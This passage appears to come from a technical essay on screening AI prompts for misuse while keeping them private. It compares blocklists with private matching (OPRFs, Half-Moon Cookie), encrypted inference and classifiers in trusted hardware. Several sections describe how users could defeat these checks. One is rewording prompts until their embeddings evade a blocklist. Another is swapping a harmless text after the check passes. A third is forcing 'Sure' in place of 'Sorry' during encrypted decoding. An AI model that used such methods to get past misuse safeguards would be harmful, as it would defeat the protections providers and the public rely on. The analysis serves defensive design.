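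Trained classifiers also make mistakes. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), some flagged harmless prompts because of suspicious words. A guard called Granite flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other guards, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tried to prevent these mistakes by training its guard on harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. A blocklist contains only forbidden examples, so it can't learn from harmless prompts in this way. Its operator can only remove an entry, lower the threshold or add an exception.

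For private screening, false alarms matter as much as missed prompts. In the earlier example with a million requests, a filter with a false alarm rate of 5.4% would refuse about 54,000 innocent requests, and one with a rate of 1.83% would refuse about 18,300. Half-Moon Cookie would expose all of these requests to the server. None of these tests could establish a false alarm rate as low as the 1 in 11,000 calculated earlier. LLaDA-Guard, for instance, raised no false alarms on 339 prompts, but its true rate could still be almost 1%.

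### Where a list would work

A list is more useful for recognising things that people put into their prompts, such as attached files, which a provider could compare with known malware. An OPRF and a list of hashes would be enough to detect exact copies. To detect variants, the provider could use Half-Moon Cookie with the fuzzy hash that its designers chose for programs.

Identifiers also suit a blocklist well. A provider might refuse to process stolen card numbers or search for the address of a protected witness. The software would first have to put each identifier into a standard form, for example by removing spaces and dashes, because an OPRF gives unrelated values to "1234 5678" and "1234-5678". Limits on the number of checks would matter even more here, because a client could otherwise try all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers.

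A list could also catch exact sequences inside a longer prompt, such as part of a dangerous virus's genome or a page from a leaked document. The software could cut the prompt into short overlapping windows, as in DNA screening. A 1,000-word prompt has 991 ten-word windows, few enough for SecureDNA's protocol to handle in well under a second.

Windows also make the check harder to defeat by accident. A copied passage of 200 words has 191 windows, and changing one word affects at most ten of them, so at least 141 would still match if someone changed five words. The check would also recognise a bad prompt that many people copy from one website, unless they rewrote it thoroughly. Common phrases would cause false alarms, so whoever writes the list would have to remove windows that also appear in ordinary text, as SecureDNA's curator does with harmless DNA.

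In all these cases, a match shows what a prompt contains but not what the sender wants. A security analyst may attach a malware file to ask how to remove it, while a criminal attaches the same file to ask how to improve it. A provider could exempt approved analysts, much as SecureDNA accepts certificates from laboratories, but it would then be judging the person instead of the request. A blocklist also can't stop someone who asks for malware that doesn't exist yet, because the prompt need not contain anything on the list.

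## How can the check be tied to the request the model answers, and at what cost?

Even with a suitable list, such as one of known malware, passing the check doesn't produce an answer. An OPRF gives the user a keyed value, and Half-Moon Cookie leaves a token on the server. The model must still receive the request, or an encrypted form of it, and it will answer whatever text it gets.

Screening is easy to defeat if nothing ties the check to the request. A user can pass the check with a soup recipe, then ask the model to improve malware. An ordinary OPRF value doesn't prevent this. In the toy group, the user would hold the number 12 as evidence for an input that hashes to 4, but a provider without the key can't tell whether 12 was computed from the recipe or the malware. Someone has to compare the text that passed with the text that reaches the model, and the privacy of the request depends on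 who does this.

### The provider as recipient

In Half-Moon Cookie, the recipient of a file confirms that it is the file the sender had checked. A provider could play this part if a separate organisation held the list:

1. The user runs the explicit check on the prompt with the list holder, which stores a token and returns a reference number.
2. The user sends the provider the prompt, the reference number and the random value that the user contributed to the token.
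3. The provider gets the embedding key from the list holder, embeds and hashes the prompt on its own machine, and runs the implicit check.
4. If the token matches, the model answers.

The token depends on a hash of the whole text, so any change made after the explicit check causes the request to fail at step 3. This blocks a user who replaces a request about soup with one about malware, but it also blocks a user who only corrects a comma.

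The provider reads every request here. The list holder doesn't see the requests that pass, but it learns who is using which provider. This would suit a case where users want to hide their requests from the list holder. For example, a government laboratory might have a secret list of passages about weapons that it can't give to AI companies, and the companies' customers wouldn't want the laboratory to read their prompts.

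A simpler design might be enough, however. The provider already has the prompt, so it could run the private comparison itself, as a synthesis company does with SecureDNA. If the list holder trusts the provider to submit the real prompt, neither needs a garbled circuit or a token. The list holder has to trust the provider in the first design too, because a provider that ignores a failed implicit check can still answer.

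Having the user run the explicit check makes the most sense when many conversations reuse the same text. A company could check its chatbot's standard instructions once and use them a thousand times, though this wouldn't cover what its customers type. Most prompts are used only once, so their senders would have to wait for the explicit check every time.

### What Half-Moon Cookie costs

Zhang and colleagues measured that wait with a server that had 12 processor cores and 32 GB of memory. Each client machine had 4 cores and 16 GB. With the fuzzy hash TLSH, one explicit check took:

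| File size | 100 list entries | 1,000 entries | 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kB | 14.2 s | 82.7 s | 781.1 s |
| 10 kB | 19.1 s | 87.7 s | 786.2 s |
| 200 kB | 207.8 s | 282.5 s | 978.3 s |
| 1,000 kB | 1,012.8 s | 1,078.3 s | 1,773.4 s |

A 5 kB file holds roughly 800 words of English, a long but not unusual prompt. Checking it against 10,000 entries takes 13 minutes.

The check's running time consists mostly of about one second per kilobyte of text plus about 0.077 seconds per list entry. At that rate, a list of a million entries would take about 77,000 seconds, or 21 hours, for a single prompt. This is a linear extrapolation from lists of at most 10,000 entries, and a real system might run out of memory or bandwidth first. Some public blocklists change every few minutes, so the list could be out of date long before the check finished.

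The implicit check takes much less time and traffic. For a 100 kB file it took 0.19 seconds and 7.2 kB of traffic, and neither figure depends on the length of the list. The fastest private similarity comparison that Zhang and colleagues tested as an alternative took 160 seconds and 34 MB. If a thousand conversations share one 5 kB text and the list has 10,000 entries, the explicit check and all the implicit checks together take just under one second per conversation.

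The server also has to cope with many users at once. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous explicit checks on 10 kB files until response times rose sharply. Dividing that number by the time for a single check gives an optimistic estimate of the server's capacity:

| List entries | Simultaneous clients at saturation | Estimated checks per day | Servers for a million checks per day |
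|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 250 | 1,130,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | About 80 | 79,000 | 13 |
| 10,000 | About 20 | 2,200 | 455 |

The time needed per kilobyte could probably fall. Most of it is spent on the client's computer working through the reusable circuit, so a faster computer or a better circuit would help. The reusable circuit has already cut the time to embed a 5 kB file from about 1,000 seconds with a conventional garbled circuit to 4.8 seconds, and the traffic from 68 GB to 60 MB.

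The work per entry is harder to avoid. A hundred servers could each check 10,000 of the million entries, but the total work would stay the same, and the client would still have to take part in every comparison. Traffic also grows with the list. The server must receive at least 281 numbers of 16 bytes for each entry, so a million entries would need at least 4.5 GB per prompt.

To avoid this growth, the server would have to skip most of the list. But which entries it can safely skip depends on the prompt, so the choice could reveal the prompt's subject. The operator could instead merge entries into fewer, wider clusters, though the system would then refuse more harmless requests.

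### Putting a neural network in the circuit

All these times are for TLSH, which compares bytes and would miss a paraphrase. Recognising a paraphrase requires an embedding, which someone has to compute with a neural network.

SealCall leaves it to the user, whom it is meant to protect, to tie the check to the request. A suspected abuser could submit the embedding of the soup recipe instead of the embedding of their real prompt. If the provider can read the prompt, the implicit check would expose the substitution, because the provider embeds the text it received and gets a value that doesn't fit the token.

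But a user who reports the embedding honestly can still cheat by rewording a forbidden prompt on their own computer until its embedding is far enough from the blocklist. Zhang and colleagues warn that this kind of search could raise the false accept rate to 100%. A neural network makes the search easier, because anyone who has its weights can calculate which changes to the wording would move the embedding most. The embedding therefore still needs a secret part that the user can't run freely.

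Half-Moon Cookie's garbled circuit can hide the secret part of a fuzzy hash with little overhead, but a neural network multiplies numbers by millions of weights. If the weights are secret, these multiplications need many AND gates, which output 1 for only one of their four possible input pairs. The reusable circuit can't disguise AND gates the way it disguises XOR gates, so much of the network would probably have to go into a one-time circuit.

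Suppose a small embedding network uses 10 million weights for each word, and each multiplication takes about 100 AND gates. A common garbling method sends 32 bytes for each AND gate, so the network would need roughly 32 GB of traffic per word. An 800-word prompt would need about 26 TB, compared with 60 MB for TLSH. Language networks also combine information from different words, so the client couldn't process the prompt in separate segments.

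A designer could save almost all of this by publishing the network and keeping only the last step secret. The user would run the network and pass its output to a small circuit. For each of 280 secret random directions, the circuit would record one bit, the sign of the output's dot product with that direction. Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart, so on average they would differ in about 14% of the bits, or 40 of the 280. Half-Moon Cookie could then compare these bits as before.

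The user could still search for a forbidden prompt whose embedding from the public network is close to that of the soup recipe. The secret directions wouldn't prevent this, because they are meant to keep nearby embeddings close together.

Rounding could also make an honest user fail the implicit check. The token has to match exactly, but two computers can round the same network's sums differently, and changing even one of the 280 bits would break the match. The user and the provider would need a version of the network that gives identical results on both machines, such as one that uses only whole numbers.

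### A model that runs on encrypted data

To hide the request from the provider as well, the user could encrypt it and have the provider run the model with homomorphic encryption. Only the user could then read the request or the answer. The provider couldn't run the implicit check in the usual way, because it would have no readable text to embed or hash.

In principle, a provider that also holds the list could do the check under encryption. In the earlier toy example, the token was 5, the server's secret was 4, and the checked file had an embedding value of 7 and a hash of 11. The provider would compute 7 + 4 × 11 − 5 = 46, which is 0 modulo 23. For the forbidden program, whose values were 12 and 3, it would get 12 + 4 × 3 − 5 = 19. The provider would then multiply the result by a random number, say 6, and add the product to the model's answer, say 9. An honest user decrypts 9 + 6 × 0 = 9.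 A user who switched the text decrypts 9 + 6 × 19 = 123, which is 8 modulo 23, and can't recover the answer without knowing the random number.

The provider must compute the embedding and the hash from the encrypted prompt itself. Otherwise, the user could supply the embedding and hash of a harmless prompt, such as the soup recipe. Computing the hash this way is hard because every bit must be correct, while CKKS, the encryption that SealCall and many encrypted language models use, introduces small errors. The user could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted prompt and the token contain the same text, but that would add a lot of work.

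HE-Guardrail avoids the problem because its guard and its model work on the same encrypted prompt, so the user has no second text to switch. The guard designed by Min and colleagues produces an encrypted "acceptance gate". If the gate is 1 for an allowed prompt and 0 for a forbidden one, the server can return

gate × answer + (1 − gate) × refusal.

The added computation depends on the guard. JBShield reuses numbers the model already computed while processing the prompt. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a fixed, compliant reply and calculates how the model's weights would need to change to make that reply more likely. This requires an extra backward pass through the model. Llama Guard 3 is a separate model, so the server has to run it in full.

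The user may get another chance to cheat while the model writes its answer. Language models write one piece of a word at a time and read each piece back before choosing the next. (These pieces are called tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens in Half-Moon Cookie.) Kanpak and Unat (2026) report in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* that existing encrypted systems need the client's help after every piece. A malicious client could return a different piece, such as "Sure" instead of "Sorry", and the model would continue from there even though the prompt had passed the check.

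Kanpak and Unat's system, AR-HE, runs the whole loop on the server, where the client can't interfere. But with GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, it took 4,630 seconds to process a prompt and 544 seconds to generate each piece of the answer.

Other systems run larger models much faster. *Cerium* (2025) divides the work among several graphics processors (GPUs). *Cachemir* (2026) keeps encrypted intermediate results so the server doesn't recompute them for every new piece. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) presents Themis, which packs the encrypted data so that the model fits on one GPU. On 30 November 2026, the start-up Belfort released a research preview called Bel-0. In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, De Poorter (2026) describes it as more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

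| System | Model | Hardware | Time to read the prompt | Time per piece of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | One H100 GPU | 4,630 s | 544 s |
| Themis | Llama 3 8B | One H100 GPU | 366 s | – |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B | Eight B200 GPUs | 43 s | – |
| Cachemir | Llama 3 8B | GPU | – | 97 s |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200 GPUs | Less than 5 s | 0.6 s |

An answer of 100 pieces, or about 75 words, would take nearly three hours with Cachemir and about a minute with Bel-0. Encryption still adds a great deal of computation. In the tests in *Cerium*, one GPU read an unencrypted prompt of 128 pieces in 0.02 seconds, while the encrypted version took about 2,000 times as long on eight GPUs.

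Belfort's *Current limitations* lists other limits of the preview. A prompt can have at most 128 pieces, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. The system serves one user at a time and keeps no history between requests. All users of the preview share one secret key, so they should enter only test data. In later versions, each user will have a separate key and must upload about 45 GB of related key material once.

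Belfort also says that Llama 3.1 8B falls far short of today's leading models in reasoning and knowledge. Providers worry most about misuse of those leading models, which nobody can yet offer in encrypted form at a useful speed. Belfort plans encrypted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

A guard might already be practical for short prompts. Llama Guard 3 is about as large as Bel-0's model, so a system as fast as Bel-0 could presumably run it on a short prompt in about five seconds. An explicit check against only 100 entries takes 14.2 seconds, although eight B200 GPUs cost far more than a 12-core server.

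The user would have to trust the provider to run the agreed guard. Belfort acknowledges that its server could run a different model and the user could not tell. A provider could switch to a guard that refuses requests on other subjects, and the user would see only an unexplained refusal.

### A model in sealed hardware

A TEE is a much faster way to keep the request from the provider. The user encrypts the prompt so that only the code inside the TEE can read it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that auditors can compare the attestation with published fingerprints of the source code. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

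For screening, the TEE would act as Half-Moon Cookie's recipient. It would decrypt the prompt, embed and hash it, run the implicit check, and send the same copy to the model. If the hardware works as intended, neither the provider's staff nor the list holder can read a prompt that passes.

Attestation also lets the list holder confirm that the code refuses any prompt without a matching token. In the first arrangement, it had to rely on the provider's word for this. The attested code has to cover the whole path from the check to the model, because if the TEE passed the prompt to an unprotected machine, someone there could read or replace it.

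Running the model in a TEE slows it little compared with homomorphic encryption. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that recent Nvidia GPUs handled 13–27% fewer requests or words in a TEE. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells this kind of service, but they also traced nearly all the delay to moving data between the GPU and the protected part of the machine. The GPU's own calculations ran at 99.8% of normal speed.

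The explicit check would still be slow if the user ran it. But the TEE can read the prompt and runs known code, so the list holder could trust it to compute the embedding without a garbled circuit. This would make a neural embedding practical, and only the private comparison with the list would remain.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, a system that splits the model between a trusted execution environment (TEE) controlled by the client and the provider's ordinary GPUs. The prompt and the answer stay in the TEE, while the GPUs do the multiplications on masked numbers.

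Suppose the TEE needs to multiply the numbers 7 and 4 by the provider's secret weights, 3 and 2, and add the results. Before the request, the TEE sends the GPU a public pair, 1 and 2, and gets back 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. For the request, it picks a secret multiplier, 5, and adds five times the public pair to its own numbers, which gives 12 and 14. The GPU returns 12 × 3 + 14 × 2 = 64. The TEE subtracts five times the GPU's earlier result, 5 × 7 = 35, and gets 29, which equals 7 × 3 + 4 × 2.

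Talaria reduced the share of the text that existing attacks could reconstruct from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%. However, the masking described in the paper appears to have a gap. In the example, the provider can double the first number it received and subtract the second, which gives 2 × 12 − 14 = 10. The mask cancels out whatever the secret multiplier is, so the result equals the same combination of the original numbers, 2 × 7 − 4. The full protocol always allows such combinations because it uses fewer public vectors than the data has dimensions, to stop the client from working out the weights. The provider also knows how its model represents each piece of a word, so it might be able to recognise the pieces from these combinations.

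Talaria's threat model is also too weak for screening, because Huang and colleagues assume that the client follows the protocol. But their design lets the provider restrict the TEE to approved software, which could include the implicit check.

### Conversations, fetched documents and answers

So far, each request has been a single text that the user writes in advance. In a chat, a new message can change the meaning of earlier ones, and the model usually processes the whole conversation again before each reply.

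Suppose a conversation has 20 exchanges of 2 kB each. Checking each exchange separately means embedding 40 kB. Checking the whole conversation every time means embedding 2 kB, then 4 kB, and so on up to 40 kB, for a total of 420 kB. At Half-Moon Cookie's rate, this would take about 7 minutes instead of 40 seconds. In both cases, the server must also go through the list 20 times, which takes about two and a half minutes with 100 entries and more than four hours with 10,000.

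Checking each message separately uses fewer resources but misses requests that the user has split across several messages. Including a hash of the previous exchange in each token could stop users from omitting or reordering messages, but the check still wouldn't cover their combined meaning. Checking the whole conversation can also fail, because one forbidden paragraph in a long, harmless chat may barely change the overall embedding. Checking short overlapping windows would still catch a copied paragraph.

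Agents add text the user may never have seen, so a check on "Summarise these 50 web pages" doesn't cover the pages. If each page has 200 kB of text and the list has 100 entries, running an explicit check on every page would take almost three hours. If the publishers had already run the explicit checks, the agent could confirm all 50 pages in about ten seconds. This could work for software packages and other fixed files, but not for pages that change with every visit. The agent would also need to check the exact text the model will read, not just the link.

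An encrypted model can't fetch a page, because only the user can decrypt its request for one. The user's computer would have to fetch the page, encrypt it and send it back, which gives a malicious user another chance to switch the text. The company running the checks could also see how often an agent acts, since Luo and colleagues' privacy analysis treats the timing of the agent's checks as public.

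An input check also can't screen the answer. A harmless question about how computer worms spread could lead a model to write a working worm. A provider that can read the answer can check it before sending it, and so can a TEE. The user would have to wait for the check instead of watching the answer appear word by word. The wait would be short for exact matches, because a 500-word answer has 491 ten-word windows and SecureDNA's protocol handles 5,000 inputs in about a third of a second.

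With an encrypted model, the server would have to run a guard on the encrypted answer and hold back the whole answer until the guard had finished. Bel-0 sends its answer piece by piece, so without that delay the user would have read most of it before the guard finished. In every arrangement, a worm the model has just invented may not resemble anything on the blocklist.

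## Can a classifier in sealed hardware do the job instead?

A provider that runs its model in a TEE can screen prompts without a private comparison. The software inside the TEE can read each prompt, so a classifier there can check the full text, allow or block the request, and release only the verdict. The provider's staff would then learn that a request was blocked, but not what it said.

Apple, Google and Meta already run models in this kind of hardware, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a similar service for businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI began testing its own system with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. OpenAI has given no date for a general release.

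### One request, from key to verdict

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for running a model this way. The design involves the model's owner, the user, and the company that runs the machines. Each wants to keep its secrets from the other two, and an attacker may control everything outside the TEE. An AI provider may both own the model and run the machines.

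Suppose the school from the earlier example uses such a system, and Ann, a pupil, asks it to write her Macbeth essay. With a classifier added, her request would depend on six steps:

1. **Measure.** When the machine starts, its hardware hashes each piece of software it loads and combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
2. **Load.** The TEE creates a secret key and a matching public key. The hardware signs the public key and the measurement, and the TEE sends them to a key server. If they are correct, the key server sends back the key to the model's encrypted weights, in a form that only this TEE can read.
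3. **Attest.** Ann's app sends the TEE a random number. The hardware signs an attestation that contains this number, the measurement and the TEE's public key. The app checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the measurement matches the published one. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.
4. **Exchange keys.** The app and the TEE agree on a shared key, and the app encrypts Ann's request with it.
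5. **Classify.** The TEE decrypts the request. The classifier reads it and decides that Ann wants the chatbot to do her homework.
6. **Release.** Ann gets an encrypted refusal, and the provider gets the verdict "refused". If the classifier had allowed the request, the model would have answered it inside the TEE.

The fourth step can use the same toy group as before. The TEE picks the secret exponent 6 and publishes 18, the remainder when 2⁶ is divided by 23. Ann's app picks 7 and sends 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. The TEE then computes 13⁶ and the app computes 18⁷. Both results leave a remainder of 6, which becomes their shared key.

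The TEE's public key has to be inside the signed attestation. Otherwise, the provider could replace it with its own, decrypt Ann's request, read it and pass it on to the TEE.

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover both. Some newer GPUs have a protected mode with its own attestation, and the processor encrypts everything it sends them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe attaching an ordinary GPU to a TEE, but they call this "not airtight" because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

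Their paper covers the first four steps and running the model, but it doesn't describe a misuse classifier or a verdict. It also requires the program to do only what is strictly necessary to answer a prompt. A verdict for the provider would be an exception, so a designer would have to specify exactly what the verdict contains, and users would have to accept it.

### What a readable prompt makes possible

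The table compares this design with Half-Moon Cookie.

| | Half-Moon Cookie | Classifier in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rules | Distance from listed examples | Any program, including a language model |
| Time to check 800 words | 14 seconds with 100 entries, 13 minutes with 10,000 | About 0.2 seconds |
| What privacy depends on | Mathematical assumptions and a server that follows the protocol | Chip makers, published code and physical security |
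| Who can change the rule unseen | The list holder | The provider, unless the measurement covers the rule |
| What a refusal reveals to the server | The embedding and the matching entry | Whatever the code releases |

The biggest difference is in the rules each method can apply. A distance filter placed Ann's request closer to that of her teacher, Ben, than to the paraphrase by another pupil, Cara. A language model can distinguish Ann's plan to "hand in" the essay from Ben's plan to "hand it out", and it can also recognise Cara's version as a paraphrase of Ann's.

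Even if Ann and Ben use exactly the same words, the TEE can check who is asking. Gloria Z (2026) suggests in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the software could require a signature from a separate authorisation service. The school could sign a certificate for each teacher, and the TEE would accept Ben's request without telling the provider who he is.

The software could also read the whole conversation, check the model's answer before releasing it, or turn an ambiguous request into a safer one. The cryptographic designs can do these things only slowly or not at all.

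However, a TEE doesn't make the classifier more accurate. In the earlier test with misleading wording, Llama Guard 3 caught only 39.5% of harmful prompts even though it could read all of them, and it would miss the same prompts inside a TEE.

The time in the table is an estimate. In the earlier speed tests, an eight-billion-parameter model, the size of Llama Guard 3, took 0.02 seconds to read an unencrypted prompt of 128 pieces. An 800-word prompt has about eight times as many pieces, and a TEE may reduce a GPU's capacity by up to 27%. The classifier would need about 0.2 seconds, a delay users would hardly notice.

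### What users have to trust

Cohere's list of what its customers must trust includes the processor and GPU with their built-in software, Intel's attestation service, the process that builds the code, and the customer's own computer. Customers don't have to trust Cohere, the cloud company or the network. Most of the software is open to inspection, but some low-level code from the hardware vendors and the cloud platform is not.

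Whoever compiles the published source code could add something to it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Ann's school, or an auditor it trusts, could then compile the program and check that its measurement matches the one in the attestation.

An OPRF depends on assumptions such as the difficulty of finding an exponent in a large group, which mathematicians anywhere can test and no company's secret would break. A TEE's security also depends on secrets held by a few chip makers. Gloria Z points out that anyone who had a chip's signing key, or could certify a new one, could produce a valid attestation for any software without having the chip. Ann's app would then send her request to an ordinary computer, and all the app's checks would pass.

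A TEE breach would also expose more people, because the attacker could read every prompt the TEE handles. Half-Moon Cookie normally reveals only refused inputs to the server.

But Half-Moon Cookie's privacy depends on a semi-honest server as well as on mathematics. A server that cheats during the implicit check can recover the whole embedding of a file that passed. Running the server's part in a TEE would prevent this, because users could verify that its code follows the protocol. If someone later broke the hardware and only read its memory, the files that had passed would still be hidden. The explicit check would remain as slow as before.

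### Who can change the rule

Attestation protects users from secret changes to the rule only if the measurement includes the rule. Suppose the hardware starts with a running value of 0. For each component, it multiplies the running value by 3, adds the component's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. If the operating system is 5, the classifier program is 11 and the classifier's instruction is 4, the value goes from 0 to 5, then to 3, then to 13.

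The instruction might be "Is this pupil asking for finished homework?" Now suppose the provider replaces it with "Is this pupil complaining about a teacher?", which has the number 9. The final value is 18 instead of 13, so Ann's app won't connect. (Real systems use a cryptographic hash, which makes it infeasible to find a different instruction with the same final value.)

If the program instead fetches its instruction after the hardware has finished measuring, the value is 3 in both cases, so Ann's app connects and the provider learns which pupils complain. Neither the program nor the classifier's weights have changed, so an auditor who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

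Auditors have found similar gaps in a real system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the system Meta built to summarise encrypted messages. The auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised users' privacy, and Meta has fixed them all. They warn that any unmeasured input can become a vulnerability.

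Gloria Z adds that the measurement must cover any setting or launch option that affects how the system behaves. The measurement must also remain accurate after launch, since a flaw in the operating system could let someone change a program after the hardware has measured it. Tinfoil, a private AI service, includes its configuration file in the measurement, and a small program that runs first enforces that configuration.

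A secret rule is harder to attest than a public one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that anyone can inspect the program in the TEE, so the program can't contain secrets. A secret blocklist would have to arrive later in encrypted form, as the model's weights do. The program could add a hash of the list to the attestation, which would show users when the list changed but not what was on it. Publishing the list would let users see what was on it but make it easier to evade. A published classifier has the same weakness, because attackers can try wordings on their own copy until one passes.

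Frequent updates make auditing harder. If a list changes every ten minutes, it has 144 versions a day, and nobody can review each one before users' apps accept it. Auditors could instead review the program that loads the list and inspect samples of the list, but users would then have to trust whoever writes the entries between inspections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that attackers could bring back a withdrawn version of the program with a known flaw if the key server still accepts its measurement.

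Attestation could also limit what a provider may monitor for without fixing every question in advance. The provider and the customer would sign a description of the permitted subjects and outputs, and the TEE would check each new question from the provider against it before answering. If the school permitted only questions about cheating, the TEE would reject the one about complaints. Another part of the program would limit each answer to "yes" or "no".

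This would give the school more control than a contract, because the TEE would reject the question before anyone saw an answer. But deciding whether a question is within the permitted subjects requires judgement, probably by a language model. A provider could ask "Is this pupil making excuses for late homework?" and learn about illnesses and family problems. Limiting each answer to one bit doesn't help much if the provider can keep asking, since 20 yes-or-no answers can identify one document among a million. The program would also need to limit how many questions the provider can ask about the same text.

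### What the verdict gives away

When Half-Moon Cookie refuses a request, the server can recover the embedding. A TEE can reveal much less, because its code controls what leaves the hardware and might send the provider only the word "refused". The provider still learns that Ann sent something the classifier flagged as a request for finished homework.

With either a TEE or a cryptographic check that reveals only one bit, the provider learns which requests failed. In the earlier example with a million requests, a TEE with the same error rates would also refuse 1,090, about 1,000 of them innocent. A provider that controlled the rule could still search for people who had a leaked memo.

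More detailed verdicts reveal more about a request. Ten categories with three levels of severity allow 30 different alerts instead of one. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* describes a safety system that shows OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares the content. Even a category such as "self-harm" would be sensitive if it came with a person's name.

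The TEE could keep the verdict from the provider by sending the refusal only to Ann. This is much simpler than the cryptographic methods for silent refusal, because the refusal can travel through the same encrypted channel as an answer. But encryption doesn't hide the length of a message. A 500-word essay takes about 3,000 bytes, while a refusal might take 100, so the provider could identify most refusals by their size. Cohere lists timing and message sizes among the risks its design doesn't fully eliminate. To hide refusals, the TEE would have to make all replies equally long and send them after the same delay.

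However, a TEE could report only the weekly total of refusals to the provider, without identifying every person refused. The provider would then notice if the classifier suddenly began refusing 10% of requests, but still couldn't tell how many of those refusals were mistakes.

The TEE could also count refusals privately and report an account only after the third. The ordinary user in the earlier example had a 63% chance of at least one wrongful refusal in 1,000 requests, but has only about an 8% chance of three or more. Someone who keeps rewording a forbidden request would still be reported after three refusals. Apple's photo system used secret shares to enforce a similar threshold, but a TEE can do it with a few lines of ordinary code.

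Any choice of threshold gives up some privacy or some power to investigate. If the threshold is three, the provider won't hear about a person whose only refused request was for help with a pathogen. If it is one, the provider will hear about 63% of these ordinary users. The TEE can apply more kinds of rules than a blocklisted OPRF, but it can't report every dangerous request and keep every wrongly refused one private.

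### Whether the hardware deserves the trust

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that safety and privacy conflict less than they usually appear to, because safety doesn't need broad access to users' data. Tetali says that encryption and attested hardware can support strong safeguards without people routinely reading the data, and that users can audit these protections instead of relying on a policy. Tetali also acknowledges unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

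Gloria Z's June 2026 essay, written during a fellowship at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, applies the argument to regulation. A government could require AI companies to pass every request through an attested safety filter that screens for misuse. An auditor could then check the attestation as Ann's app does, without reading anyone's conversations. The same method could show that a government wasn't using the system for surveillance. Companies are already building this hardware into products to sell privacy, so regulators wouldn't have to persuade them to build it from nothing.

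Attestation shows what one TEE is running, but not what the provider runs elsewhere. A provider could send auditors the attestation of its filtered system while offering favoured customers an unfiltered copy. To rule this out, an auditor would have to account for all the provider's chips. Gloria Z says nobody has a settled design for this, and considers trust in the chip makers' keys the biggest open question. The unfiltered copy wouldn't affect Ann's privacy as long as her own request went to an attested machine, but it would matter to an outside organisation that relied on the provider to enforce its blocklist.

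The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is more sceptical. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, compare server-side AI with secure messaging, where encryption helps guarantee mathematically that the company can't read messages. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* also favours local AI, and says that promises about sealed cloud hardware rest on "shaky foundations", especially when the possible attacker is a company as powerful as Meta.

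Running the model locally would give Ann better privacy, but the provider could no longer refuse requests, because whoever controls the computer can remove the classifier or ignore its output. Ann also can't run a large model locally if its owner won't release the weights. For the most capable models, the choice is therefore between a TEE, very slow encryption and a provider that can read everything.

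The sceptics' point about powerful operators is stronger. Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can defeat some Intel and AMD TEEs. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* responds that these products' security models don't cover physical access. This fairly describes what the makers promise, and that promise may be enough when the machines belong to a company with no interest in the prompts. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs a chip from who secures it.

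But an AI provider may run the TEEs in its own data centre. The company that users want to keep out then has physical access to the machines, which the makers' promise doesn't cover. Renting machines from a separate cloud company would help, because the two companies would have to cooperate to attack the hardware.

Other attacks need no physical access. Attackers can sometimes use software on the same machine to infer secrets from the processor's behavior, such as its timing. Makers can fix many of these weaknesses, but Gloria Z notes that some come from features that make processors fast, so removing those features would slow the processors down.

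The failures that Miller describes at smaller providers in 2026 had simpler causes. In one case, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. Its breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside the TEE and ran malicious code. Venice's encryption had a weakness that would have let an insider read the model's answers.

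None of these cases required breaking a chip. Miller concludes that a TEE helps only if the provider uses it. A classifier, a way to update its rules and a channel for its verdicts would each add code to the TEE, and that code could contain similar flaws. Three cases are too few to show how often such systems fail, and cryptographic systems also have flaws in the software around them, as SecureDNA did.

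More careful auditing would probably catch many of them. Trail of Bits found the problems in WhatsApp's system before its launch, while four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed the Venice flaw. Teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reported part of the weakness there months before the attack but missed the two steps the attacker used. Miller says that the software these smaller providers use has had only one professional audit, of a shared component, and that none of the providers he knows of offers rewards for finding flaws in it.

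## What does a provider need besides the power to refuse?

A private check gives the provider one answer per request, pass or refuse, whether a garbled circuit or a classifier in a TEE does the checking. Providers that look for misuse do more than this. OpenAI uses classifiers, hash-matching and blocklists to find suspicious content, takes reports from users, has staff review some of what it finds, and restricts accounts. Every task beyond refusing requires extra information, and someone loses privacy when the provider gets it:

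| Task | Information required | Who loses privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Link related requests | A record of earlier requests, including those that passed | Every user, almost all of them innocent |
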